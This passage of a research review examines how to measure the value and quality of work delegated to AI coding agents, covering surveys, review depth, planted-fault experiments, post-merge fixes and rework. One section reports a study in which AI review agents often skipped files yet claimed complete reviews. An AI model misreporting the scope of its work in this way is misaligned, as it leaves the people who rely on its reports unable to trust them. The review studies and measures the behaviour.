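| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On 8% of days in the latest quarter, a contributor merged work that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is based on two days out of 101, and the share fell before it rose, so the change since late 2025 is better evidence.

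Merged code is a stricter test of success than a user moving on without complaint, because somebody decided to accept it. The time estimates are still rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no human estimates for these pull requests to check them against. Even if the models' estimates are double the true times, 8% of days still contained over 12 hours of work. An engineer who worked for several days before recording any changes would also appear to have done it all in one day, but this wouldn't explain the increase unless the habit had become more common.

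Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or differently. The data don't measure how long the engineers worked or whether anyone needed what they added.

### Faster, or more valuable?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value: how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

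The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and expected 2.5× for March 2027.

Cadillac tasks would produce a gap in this direction, but METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If making it with AI takes a tenth of the working week, and AI doesn't help with anything else, the academic's speed-up is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, even if the website hardly matters. Fewer people may do such work than METR expected, or respondents may not separate speed from value when they answer.

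Respondents to METR's survey may have overstated how much value they gained. One question asked about the fraction of value, and another asked how long equally valuable work would take. The two were supposed to mirror each other, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also reviewed seven people who had reported gains of 10× or more on at least two value questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the early-2025 trial. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

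So 1.4× to 2× is a weak estimate of the true gain in value. The survey is better evidence that people asked about speed give a larger number than people asked about value, and many companies ask only about speed.

Before handing over a task, people could also write down the longest they would be willing to spend on it by hand, which takes little effort and gives a rough estimate of $v$. If that limit is lower than the estimated time by hand, an evaluator would credit the agent with the limit instead, so the 80-hour portal update would count for 30 hours at most.

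### The case for doing the extra work

A task with a low $v$ can still be worth delegating if $C$ is even lower. If the shop developer's chart page took three minutes to request and two to check, it would be worth delegating at a value of 20 minutes. In its survey report, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code that people say they would normally put off. Anthropic suggests that these fixes could add up to larger gains.

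Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that even barely useful code has a minimum value. Most of his colleagues get a speed-up of less than 25× on such code, for example a chart of how a project's tasks depend on each other. A researcher who chooses to spend an hour on it with an agent must think the result is worth at least an hour of writing important code by hand. The result would have taken up to 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an hour on important code.

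The argument assumes that people choose well, and Kwa admits that they may produce extra code because it is fun. Even if they do choose well, 4% is a very low floor. Whether they choose well also matters considerably for a larger estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else, which implies that they now produce $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ times as much research. His colleague Nate Rush replied that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The same formula then gives about 1.6 times as much research.

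Some extra work is useful because it improves the main task. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey now investigates three or four approaches before committing, instead of taking the first plausible one. The rejected prototypes would look like waste if valued separately. Other extra work may bring benefits later or never. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) asked employees at the software company JetBrains what value their week's work with coding agents had created. Of the technical respondents' answers, 59% included experiments and learning that had not yet brought anything tangible.

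Delegating a task can also take a little of other people's time. In the same survey, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they estimated that dealing with it took 1.6 hours a week on average. If the support team has to read the shop developer's new chart page and ask questions about it, the page takes more time in total than her five minutes.

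Several developers told Choudhuri and colleagues that agents do low-priority tasks in the background while the developers work on more important ones. One said that individual tasks may not finish faster, but more gets done in the same time. A trial in which people do one task at a time would miss this, and Deng thinks METR's trials may have understated AI's potential for that reason. Among the seven people whose transcripts she analysed, those who ran more agents at once generally saved more time.

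| Person | Average main agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Person A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work at the start, which sometimes lets an agent run for one to three hours while he starts others. He also used Claude Code for far longer each day than anyone else, and a sample of seven people is too small to separate the effect of running agents in parallel from the effect of longer use. Deng adds that the extra tasks may be less valuable.

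Benchmarks suggest that parallel work helps most on long tasks. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) tested coding agents that could split a job among several parallel sub-agents. This raised the share of tests passed on some long tasks by up to six percentage points, but did not help on the short issues in SWE-bench Verified. Deng recommends that future trials let people work on several issues at the same time, or give them larger issues that suit several agents. Such a trial would capture more of what agents can do, but it would also allow more Cadillac tasks, so the researchers would need to ask which finished jobs anyone had wanted.

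## What does review catch at different depths?

The cost formula for delegating a subtask depends on $d$, the share of faults that review catches, but the worked example used invented values. To measure $d$, an evaluator needs to know how closely the reviewer checked the work and which faults it contained.

### Four levels of review

Suppose the shop developer has the export code that mishandles orders in a second currency. She could check it at four levels.

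| Level | What she does | What software can log |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the report | Reads the agent's summary and accepts the work | Time from the agent's last message to acceptance, with no files opened |
| Running tests | Runs the automated tests or tries the download herself | Which tests ran, on which inputs, and the results |
| Reading the changes | Goes through the new code | Share of changed lines opened, time on each file, comments |
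| Re-deriving the result | Works out some customers' totals from the raw orders and compares them with the file | Her own calculation, the time it took, and whether the two results agree |

Deeper review usually catches more, but not always. Tests that use only the main currency miss the currency fault. Someone reading the code has to notice that a step is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. Recalculating totals exposes the fault only if the reviewer happens to pick a customer who paid in the second currency. But if the file contained the support staff's private notes, she could see them by opening it, without reading any code.

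### What a log of a review leaves out

Code-hosting sites already record some of what reviewers do. *AIDev* (2026), a data set of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, includes 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on specific lines of code. But a review without comments could mean that the reviewer read everything and found nothing wrong, or read nothing. Logging which lines the reviewer opened would help distinguish these cases, although people can scroll through code without taking it in.

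Even a record of where people look is hard to interpret. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written, and different participants saw the same passage with and without the label. The label made people look for longer, by up to 60% on one 25-line passage. It did not change how far their eyes jumped between points, and the researchers treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading.

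Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only spent longer on it. Jump length is an indirect measure, though, so the extra time may have been useful. The researchers did not score whether participants found the faults planted in the files.

### What supervising an agent involves

Reviewing finished work is only part of the job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They describe four forms of oversight:

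- A priori control comes before the request. Developers limit what the agent may do, for example with a list of things it must never delete, and write standing instructions for the project.
- Co-planning means drafting a plan with the agent and breaking the task into pieces that can each have their own test.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong.
- Post hoc review means checking the result and correcting it.

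Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because participants mostly delegated small tasks, which agents finish quickly and are easier to review afterwards. The participants' habits may therefore be a poor guide to how people supervise a two-day job.

How closely developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent run freely on a prototype for a demonstration. Review could also take several passes, since an agent asked to fix one thing may change others. In the worked example, deep review finds a fault in 15% of jobs, so a second ten-minute review after each repair would add an average of 1.5 minutes per job. Repeated reviews could add far more on a long task with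 several rounds of corrections.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to save effort:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know, such as an unfamiliar code library.

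The last shortcut is a problem for measuring delegation quality because people may most want help where they are least able to check it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". A log would record this as a complete reading of the changes.

Interviews rely on what people say they do. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, researchers instead watched 19 developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers started from Sheridan's model of how people supervise automated machines such as autopilots. It has five stages (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn), and the researchers ended up with seven. The last column of the table matches each stage to a term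 in the cost formula.

| Stage | What the developer does | Cost term |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria, often over several rounds with the agent | Briefing $b$ |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Review $r$ |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent runs | None, if the time is useful |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what she wanted | Review $r$ |
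| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct, then reviews again | Repair $f$, plus more review |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work herself, then reviews again | Repair $f$, plus more review |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that guide the agent on later tasks | Spread over later tasks |

Sheridan's model separates the initial plan from the instructions to the machine. With a language model, a plan written in ordinary language already serves as the instructions, so teaching mostly happens after something has gone wrong. Updating assets doesn't fit a formula for a single subtask. If the shop developer spends 20 minutes writing down how the shop stores its orders, counting all of that time toward the export code would make delegating that code look worse than it was.

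The researchers then applied the seven stages to 102 long Reddit threads from May to August 2026. In the first 30 threads they analysed, 366 of the 1,114 relevant quotations were about review and only 73 about monitoring. Developers also handed review to other agents more often than any other stage. Some used a model from a different company to check the first model's work, and others ran separate passes for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity.

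Both studies describe what supervisors do but not how many faults they catch. The 40-minute limit kept the observed tasks short. Participants had also seen Sheridan's model before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work. The researchers chose the Reddit threads with the most information about supervision, so the people who wrote them probably supervise more deliberately than most.

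### Who checks, and has checking changed?

Pull request data cover far more people, though in less detail. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examines 9,427 pull requests by coding agents, 6,819 of which developers accepted. It compares core developers, roughly the fifth who wrote or reviewed the largest share of their project's pull requests, with everyone else, whom it calls peripheral. Of the accepted pull requests, only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments, and developers left the agent's code unchanged in about three quarters.

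Many projects run automated checks, such as tests, on each proposed change. To see whether developers waited for these checks before merging, Cynthia and colleagues looked only at pull requests that the same person had assigned to the agent and merged, 5,319 from peripheral developers and 1,018 from core developers.

| State of the automated checks at merging | Peripheral | Core |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 43.1% | 51.2% |
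| At least one did not pass | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| None ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |

The published shares add up to only 82% and 79%, so about a fifth of the pull requests fall into none of these groups. Still, peripheral developers merged without any checks almost twice as often as core developers. Core developers also commented more, with a median of 3.6 review comments per pull request, compared with 2.0 for peripheral developers.

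Peripheral developers may have been less careful, but other explanations are possible. The two groups worked on different projects, some of which may have had no automated tests to run. They also gave agents different work, with core developers concentrating on documentation and tests. A small group of peripheral developers used agents very heavily, so their habits may strongly affect these percentages. The data end in August 2025, only a few months after some of the agents appeared.

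Studying the same developers over time removes some of these differences, but it risks blaming agents for changes that would have happened anyway. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, using 11 measures. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

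The one large change Awan links to agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Measures of testing improved slightly. Longer descriptions may help reviewers, but agents can write them, so they are weak evidence that developers are putting in more effort. Developers in the comparison group could have used AI tools that leave no trace in a repository, so AI might still have contributed to the wider trend. Faster reviews may not have caught fewer faults, since an experienced reviewer can be both quick and accurate.

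### Planting faults that the evaluator knows about

The direct way to measure $d$ is to plant faults in some of the work, give all of it to reviewers who don't know which pieces are faulty, and count how many faults they find. Some pieces should be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every fault without distinguishing good work from bad. With few planted faults, the estimate is imprecise. If a reviewer finds 7 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

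Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it contained a visible defect that made the automated checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and they chose when to stop.

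| Tasks with a silent defect | Share in which the participant fixed it |
|---|---|
| First round | 28% (10 of 36) |
| Second round | 51% (18 of 35) |
| Hardest task | 8% |
| Easiest task | 75% |
| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced (7 people) | 57% |

The researchers designed these defects to pass the supplied checks, so participants caught them only by looking further. Because $d$ ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault, no single value describes "a careful review". The improvement in the second round may overstate how well people would do at work, because participants had already seen how their first three solutions turned out and knew that the agent could mislead them.

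Participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's two tasks. So it may be worth asking reviewers whether they checked more closely than usual, and it may be a mistake to rely on how sure they feel.

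People who caught the defect took 10.8 minutes per task on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits people stopping to read and think. A log that measured effort by keystrokes would have counted that time as idle. Typing speed, cursor movement and heart rate did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones, and gaze patterns did not do so reliably.

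Some participants missed defects because they ran only generic checks, and others because they misread evidence of the defect. A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

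### What reviewing agents read, and what they report

Developers who hand review to another agent have to decide whether to believe its report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such reports are with five review jobs, including a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Each job contained one to four planted faults. All the files for a job fitted in the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review.

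The researchers compared the files the agent had read, according to its tool-use record, with the files it reported reading and the planted faults it reported. They counted a file as read if the agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs in total.

| Files read, and what the report said | Runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file | 366 | 32.4% |
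| Not every file, and the report said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Not every file, and the report did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Not every file, but the report claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs, and in four out of five of those they hid or denied this in their reports. Reviews falsely reported as complete missed faults about 1.8 times as often as reviews that covered every file. The false claim did not itself cause the misses, and the groups of runs being compared had different mixes of jobs and models. Reviews that were openly partial missed the most faults, but their readers know there is more to check.

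Agents rarely reported a fault unless they had read all the evidence for it. They reported 83.2% of faults when every line needed to identify the fault had reached them, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents missed about half of the planted faults overall, so these rates imply that they had not read all the evidence in around four fifths of the misses. In the rest, they had read the evidence in full but did not report the fault. Logs show more reliably what an agent has read than what a person has read, because an agent's log contains the exact text that reached the model, whereas a person may open a file without reading it.

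Smyth and colleagues then ran six of the models another 1,200 times, either requiring them to pass parts of the review to subagents or forbidding it. Requiring subagents raised the share of runs that covered every file, although the increase was not clear for one of the GPT models. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. For the Claude models, that share was higher with subagents than without. This comparison is hard to interpret because subagents also changed which reviews remained incomplete, perhaps leaving only the hardest. With fewer incomplete reviews overall, explicit false claims became less common.

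The researchers made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and refined them mainly against one company's model. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as rates for everyday reviews. The shop developer can still guard against false claims easily. If the agent says it has checked every file, a short program can compare that claim with the list of files it opened.

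Benchmarks built on real bugs give very different estimates of what AI reviewers catch. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that even the strongest systems detected only about a third of known defects, and one commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewing agent's top five comments caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. The two benchmarks use different bugs and reviewers, so the gap does not show that AI reviewers have improved by that much.

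The second pair of figures is relevant to deciding whether to add an AI reviewer after a human one. Bugs that human reviewers missed were harder for the agent to catch too, but it still caught almost two thirds of them. Its catch rate for all the bugs people miss is probably lower, because the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually found.

### Has anyone randomised review depth?

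No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to review an agent's work at different depths. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order of the defects, and Khojah and colleagues varied the label on the code, but both let people choose how closely to look. The closest experiment with people is the fact-checking study by He and colleagues, in which one group had to rate every passage of evidence and was less accurate. Its participants were checking claims about the world, which is very different from reviewing two days of code.

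*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) comes closer to the question, but its reviewers are AI models. It varies the models' effort settings as they review code changes that look right but are wrong. It also scores whether a review identifies the faulty behaviour, since a reviewer can reject bad code for the wrong reason. The study includes 35 correct changes to measure false alarms, which is too few for precise estimates.

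Unless review depth is assigned at random, its effect is hard to separate from the reasons for choosing it. Reviewers tend to look harder at changes that seem risky, and risky changes contain more faults. In records of ordinary work, deeply reviewed changes could therefore have more faults after acceptance than lightly reviewed ones, even if deeper review helps.

A trial could be fairly small. If the reviews were independent, distinguishing a 40% detection rate from a 60% rate would take about 97 reviews of faulty work at each depth, or nearly 400 for all four. At ten minutes each, that is about 65 hours of reviewers' time, which would cost roughly \$10,000 at the rate of pay in METR's early-2025 trial. That is far less than the cost of a completion-time trial able to detect a 10% change. Including sound work to measure false alarms would add to the cost, as would re-deriving results, which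 takes longer than ten minutes. The researchers would also have to plant faults that resemble the ones agents make.

The trial would measure the effect of asking people to review more deeply, but some would not do so. A developer told to read every line may still skim, so the researchers would need to check afterwards whether she could explain what the code does.

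## What do rework and defects found after acceptance show?

Suppose the shop developer studies the export code for ten minutes, sees nothing wrong and merges it on Tuesday. But the code still adds up orders in the second currency as if they were in the first. An evaluator who scores the job that evening records a quick success. The cost $L$ in the formula begins only when a customer who paid in the second currency checks her totals.

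Scoring at acceptance especially overrates agents if their remaining faults are silent. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent.

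Acceptance rates don't include defects found after acceptance. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with the agent Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports merge rates of about 80% for agents' pull requests, whether one person or several handled them. Its data leave out reverts and later fixes.

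### How long to watch, and what to count as a fix

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, from popular open-source projects in roughly the first half of 2025. They used a two-step search to look for later pull requests that repaired the earlier ones.

In the first step, a later pull request counted as a candidate if it merged in the same project within 30 days, carried the label "fix", and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as change logs that almost every pull request touches. The second step was to judge whether the candidate repaired the specific change made in the earlier pull request. Two of the researchers judged 50 pairs and agreed on 45, and a language model then judged the rest. One of the researchers rechecked a sample and confirmed 90% of the pairs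 that the model had called repairs.

The table covers the period for which the researchers had both agents' and people's pull requests.

| Author of the merged work | Pull requests watched for 30 days | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 20.9% | 3.7% |
| People | 4,063 | 14.7% | 2.3% |

Within the 218 projects that had both kinds, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Fixes were rare enough that odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so agents' work was roughly 1.6 times as likely to need one.

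The rates depend far more on how a fix is defined than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Counting only verified fixes instead of all candidates cuts the agents' rate by more than four fifths. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and Shihab in which people changed agents' code less often than human code after merging, but their changes to agents' code were more often corrections. Counting every later change could therefore reverse the comparison and make agents look better than people.

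A 30-day window is probably long enough to catch faults that users run into at once, since half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. But a fault in the shop's yearly sales report could take eleven months to surface. A longer window would leave more records incomplete, and a third of the agents' pull requests were already left out of the main count because the data ended less than 30 days after they merged. Also, by the time a one-year follow-up is complete, hardly anyone will still be using the agent it describes.

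Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their rates as minimums because the rates leave out slower fixes, fixes made in other files and fixes folded into a larger change. Work with an unnoticed fault also counts as sound. This could distort the comparison if people keep working on the files that agents have just changed, because they would then notice agents' faults sooner.

The measured difference is small in practice. Agents' work needed about 1.3 more verified fixes per 100 merges. Each missed fault added 200 minutes in the worked example, so the extra fixes would add less than three minutes per delegated job on average. If every candidate were a real fix, the difference would be 6.2 per 100 and the added time about 12 minutes, well below the 29 minutes that delegation with deep review saved.

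### Is a cheap repair still a mistake?

Of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work, the same agent opened 69.6%, a person 27.4% and a different agent 3.0%. The same-agent share varies by product, from 59% for OpenAI's Codex to 95% for GitHub Copilot. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human work. In about three quarters of the agent-opened fixes whose authorship the researchers could trace, every commit (saved change) came from an agent.

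"The same agent" here means the same product. A person may well have noticed the fault, described it and approved the repair, and the data don't show how long that took. The high share also partly reflects who does the work in each project, since Copilot will write most of the fixes where it writes most of the changes.

Still, an agent that can repair its own faults lowers $L$, which can change which choice was best. Suppose the shop developer notices a wrong total on Wednesday morning, asks the agent for a correction and checks it, all in 15 minutes. If the agent gets the code right 80% of the time and she skips the review, the job takes her 5 minutes of briefing plus an average of 3 minutes for faults, compared with 60 minutes by hand. Skipping the review was then a good decision, even though it let Tuesday's fault through. With the worked example's figures, skipping review takes the least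 time on average until a missed fault takes 40 minutes more to deal with than a caught one. Deep review takes the least time when the difference exceeds 80 minutes.

All this depends on someone noticing the fault quickly, before it does harm. A correction on Wednesday doesn't help a customer who has already sent the wrong total to her accountant, and no repair can undo the exposure of the support staff's private notes. Faults can also spread, since agents fail more often when they build on broken code. An evaluator therefore has to count the damage done before the repair as well as the minutes spent on it. If the developer had no reason to expect to notice the fault, she made a poor choice even if the fault turned out to be minor.

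### Was the brief, the agent or the reviewer at fault?

An evaluator can't infer who caused a fault from who repaired it. In the export code, the developer may never have mentioned that the shop sells in two currencies, the agent may have overlooked a visible currency column, and the reviewer may have tested only orders in the main currency. All three could be true at once, and correcting any one might have prevented the fault, so shares of blame need not add up to 100%.

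With an agent, an evaluator can test the brief's part in a fault by running the same brief again. Suppose the currency fault appears in 16 of 20 new runs, but in only one of 20 after the evaluator adds a sentence about the second currency. Most of the problem then came from the brief. If the fault had appeared in only one of the 20 original runs, the developer would mostly have been unlucky. To test the reviewer's part, the evaluator could give the faulty code to several colleagues for ten minutes each. If four out of five miss the fault, the developer's own miss is weak evidence of carelessness, and the evaluator can then ask whether ten minutes was enough.

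These tests don't show whether she should have delegated the code. She may have been right to delegate it but briefed the agent badly, in which case improving the brief would have been a better remedy than doing the work herself. She can be faulted for leaving out the second currency only if she knew, or could easily have found out, that some customers paid in it.

These tests require the original brief, which a public pull request might not include. The judges in *Who Finishes the Job?* worked from titles, descriptions, commit messages and code.

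Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for warning signs visible at merge time. Across all projects combined, work that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But within a single project, with the number of files held constant, work with more review comments and other review activity was more likely to need a fix, probably because reviewers looked more closely at risky changes.

Within projects, the number of commits was the strongest predictor of a later fix. Having ten times as many commits was associated with 6.1 times the odds of a fix. For a more typical difference, such as five commits instead of two, the odds would be about 1.7 times as high. A job that took many rounds before merging is probably worth checking again a week later.

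### Rework before acceptance

Some of the extra work that faulty output causes falls on colleagues who send it back after the agent's last message and before the merge. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured this across firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. Their August version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes and completed tasks, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

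Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm goes from 100 finished issues a month to 130 after adopting agents, while a firm that has not yet adopted them goes from 100 to 120 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 10 issues a month. The method assumes that both firms' output would have changed by the same amount without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilots take different amounts of time at different firms, for reasons unrelated to growth.

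An updated version appeared in November with data up to August 2026. The August review figures in the table come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, and the November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Change after adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
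|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

The August estimates ruled out a rise in finished issues of more than 12%, but three months later the central estimate was above 12%. Newer agents, longer practice with them or the different set of firms could each explain the change. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code did.

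The August version also found that reviewers requested changes on 25% of pull requests after adoption, up from 13%. There were 123 pull requests after adoption for every 100 before, so the number that passed without requested changes rose by only about 6%, from 87 to roughly 92.

Reviewers may have spent longer on each pull request because agents produce worse drafts. Pull requests did not get larger, so the extra time was not simply due to more code, and Chen and Stratton's model allows AI to lower the quality of drafts as well as speed up coding. But reviewers may also have become stricter. An engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed described a new rule, introduced after AI-written code caused outages, that a senior colleague had to approve such code. Reviewers may also just look longer at code they believe to be AI-written, as participants did in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment.

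A longer queue explains only part of the delay. In the November figures, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to begin, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

The number of finished issues could also understate the gain if each issue had grown. To check this, Chen and Stratton predicted from each issue how long an engineer would need to finish it, and found no change in the average. They can't rule out that other changes firms made when they adopted agents, such as a reorganisation, also affected output.

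According to Woodruff, the updated version found no significant change in bug reports per developer. He concludes that reviewers are catching the extra faults, and withdraws his earlier claim that most teams had begun to approve AI code without reading it. He adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is a poor substitute for counting outages. He also notes that time to approval falls both when reviewers get better tools and when they stop reading, so only what happens after the merge can distinguish the two.

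So a developer's own record can look excellent while the firm gains little. She opens a third more pull requests, but her colleagues do much of the added review and rework. An evaluator who counts only her time sets $r$ close to zero.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar tapering in open-source data, with large gains in coding activity and much smaller ones in releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not.

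### Costs that belong to no single pull request

A project can also become harder to work on without anyone filing a bug report. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, tracked two signs of this in open-source projects. One is the number of warnings from a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. The other is cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow.

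The study dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. It compared each adopting project with similar ones that had not yet adopted agents, allowing for size and activity. It analysed 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool separately from 117 that already showed traces of AI-assisted code editors.

| Average change after adoption | Agents were the first AI tool | AI editor already in use |
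|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

The projects that were new to AI gained speed, while those that already had AI editors gained almost none. Complexity rose in both groups, and in the projects new to AI it was about 21% higher in the month of adoption and about 49% higher five months later.

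The evidence that agents caused the rise is weaker for the second group. Two months before the first agent pull request, its complexity was already significantly higher than that of the comparison projects, and there were only 73 of those projects. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu acknowledge these early differences as a limitation. Warnings are also not defects, and many will never cause a failure.

If the rise is real, it makes every later job slower, including those the shop developer does by hand. The slowdown isn't tied to one pull request, so a 30-day search for fixes would miss it. Measuring whole projects captures the slowdown but can't show which of the developer's decisions to delegate caused it.

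### What the person no longer knows

The person who accepts the work may also be less able to change it later. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who had built a game with an agent understood their code less well than those who had used a chatbot. They also lost most of their lead when everyone had 20 minutes to extend their own game with only the chatbot to help. The students had to add another way to win, colour the symbols and add a reset button.

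When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent users' small remaining lead became a deficit. They think the agent gave people better starting code but a weaker understanding of it, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. It is less certain that the effects cancelled out than that understanding was weaker, because the first claim relies on a statistical adjustment for code quality, which the agent itself had changed.

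Among chatbot users, those who knew more about web development wrote better first versions. Agent users all scored well on the first version, and differences in their knowledge showed only in their answers to questions about the code. An evaluator who looked only at the finished game could not have told which agent users would be able to maintain it.

How people used the agent seems to matter too. Those who accepted its changes one file at a time scored 0.78 on the questions, compared with 0.62 for those who accepted them by sending the next request. But the groups had only seven and six people, and the first group knew more to begin with.

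The shop developer would normally still have an agent when she changed the export code. Poor understanding would then add less typing time than this experiment suggests. Instead, it would lead her to write vaguer briefs and review the agent's work less well, which the students' second task did not measure. The experiment also used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. Its main advantage over the other studies is that students were randomly assigned to work with or without the agent, and everyone built the same thing.

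### Did agents and people get the same work?

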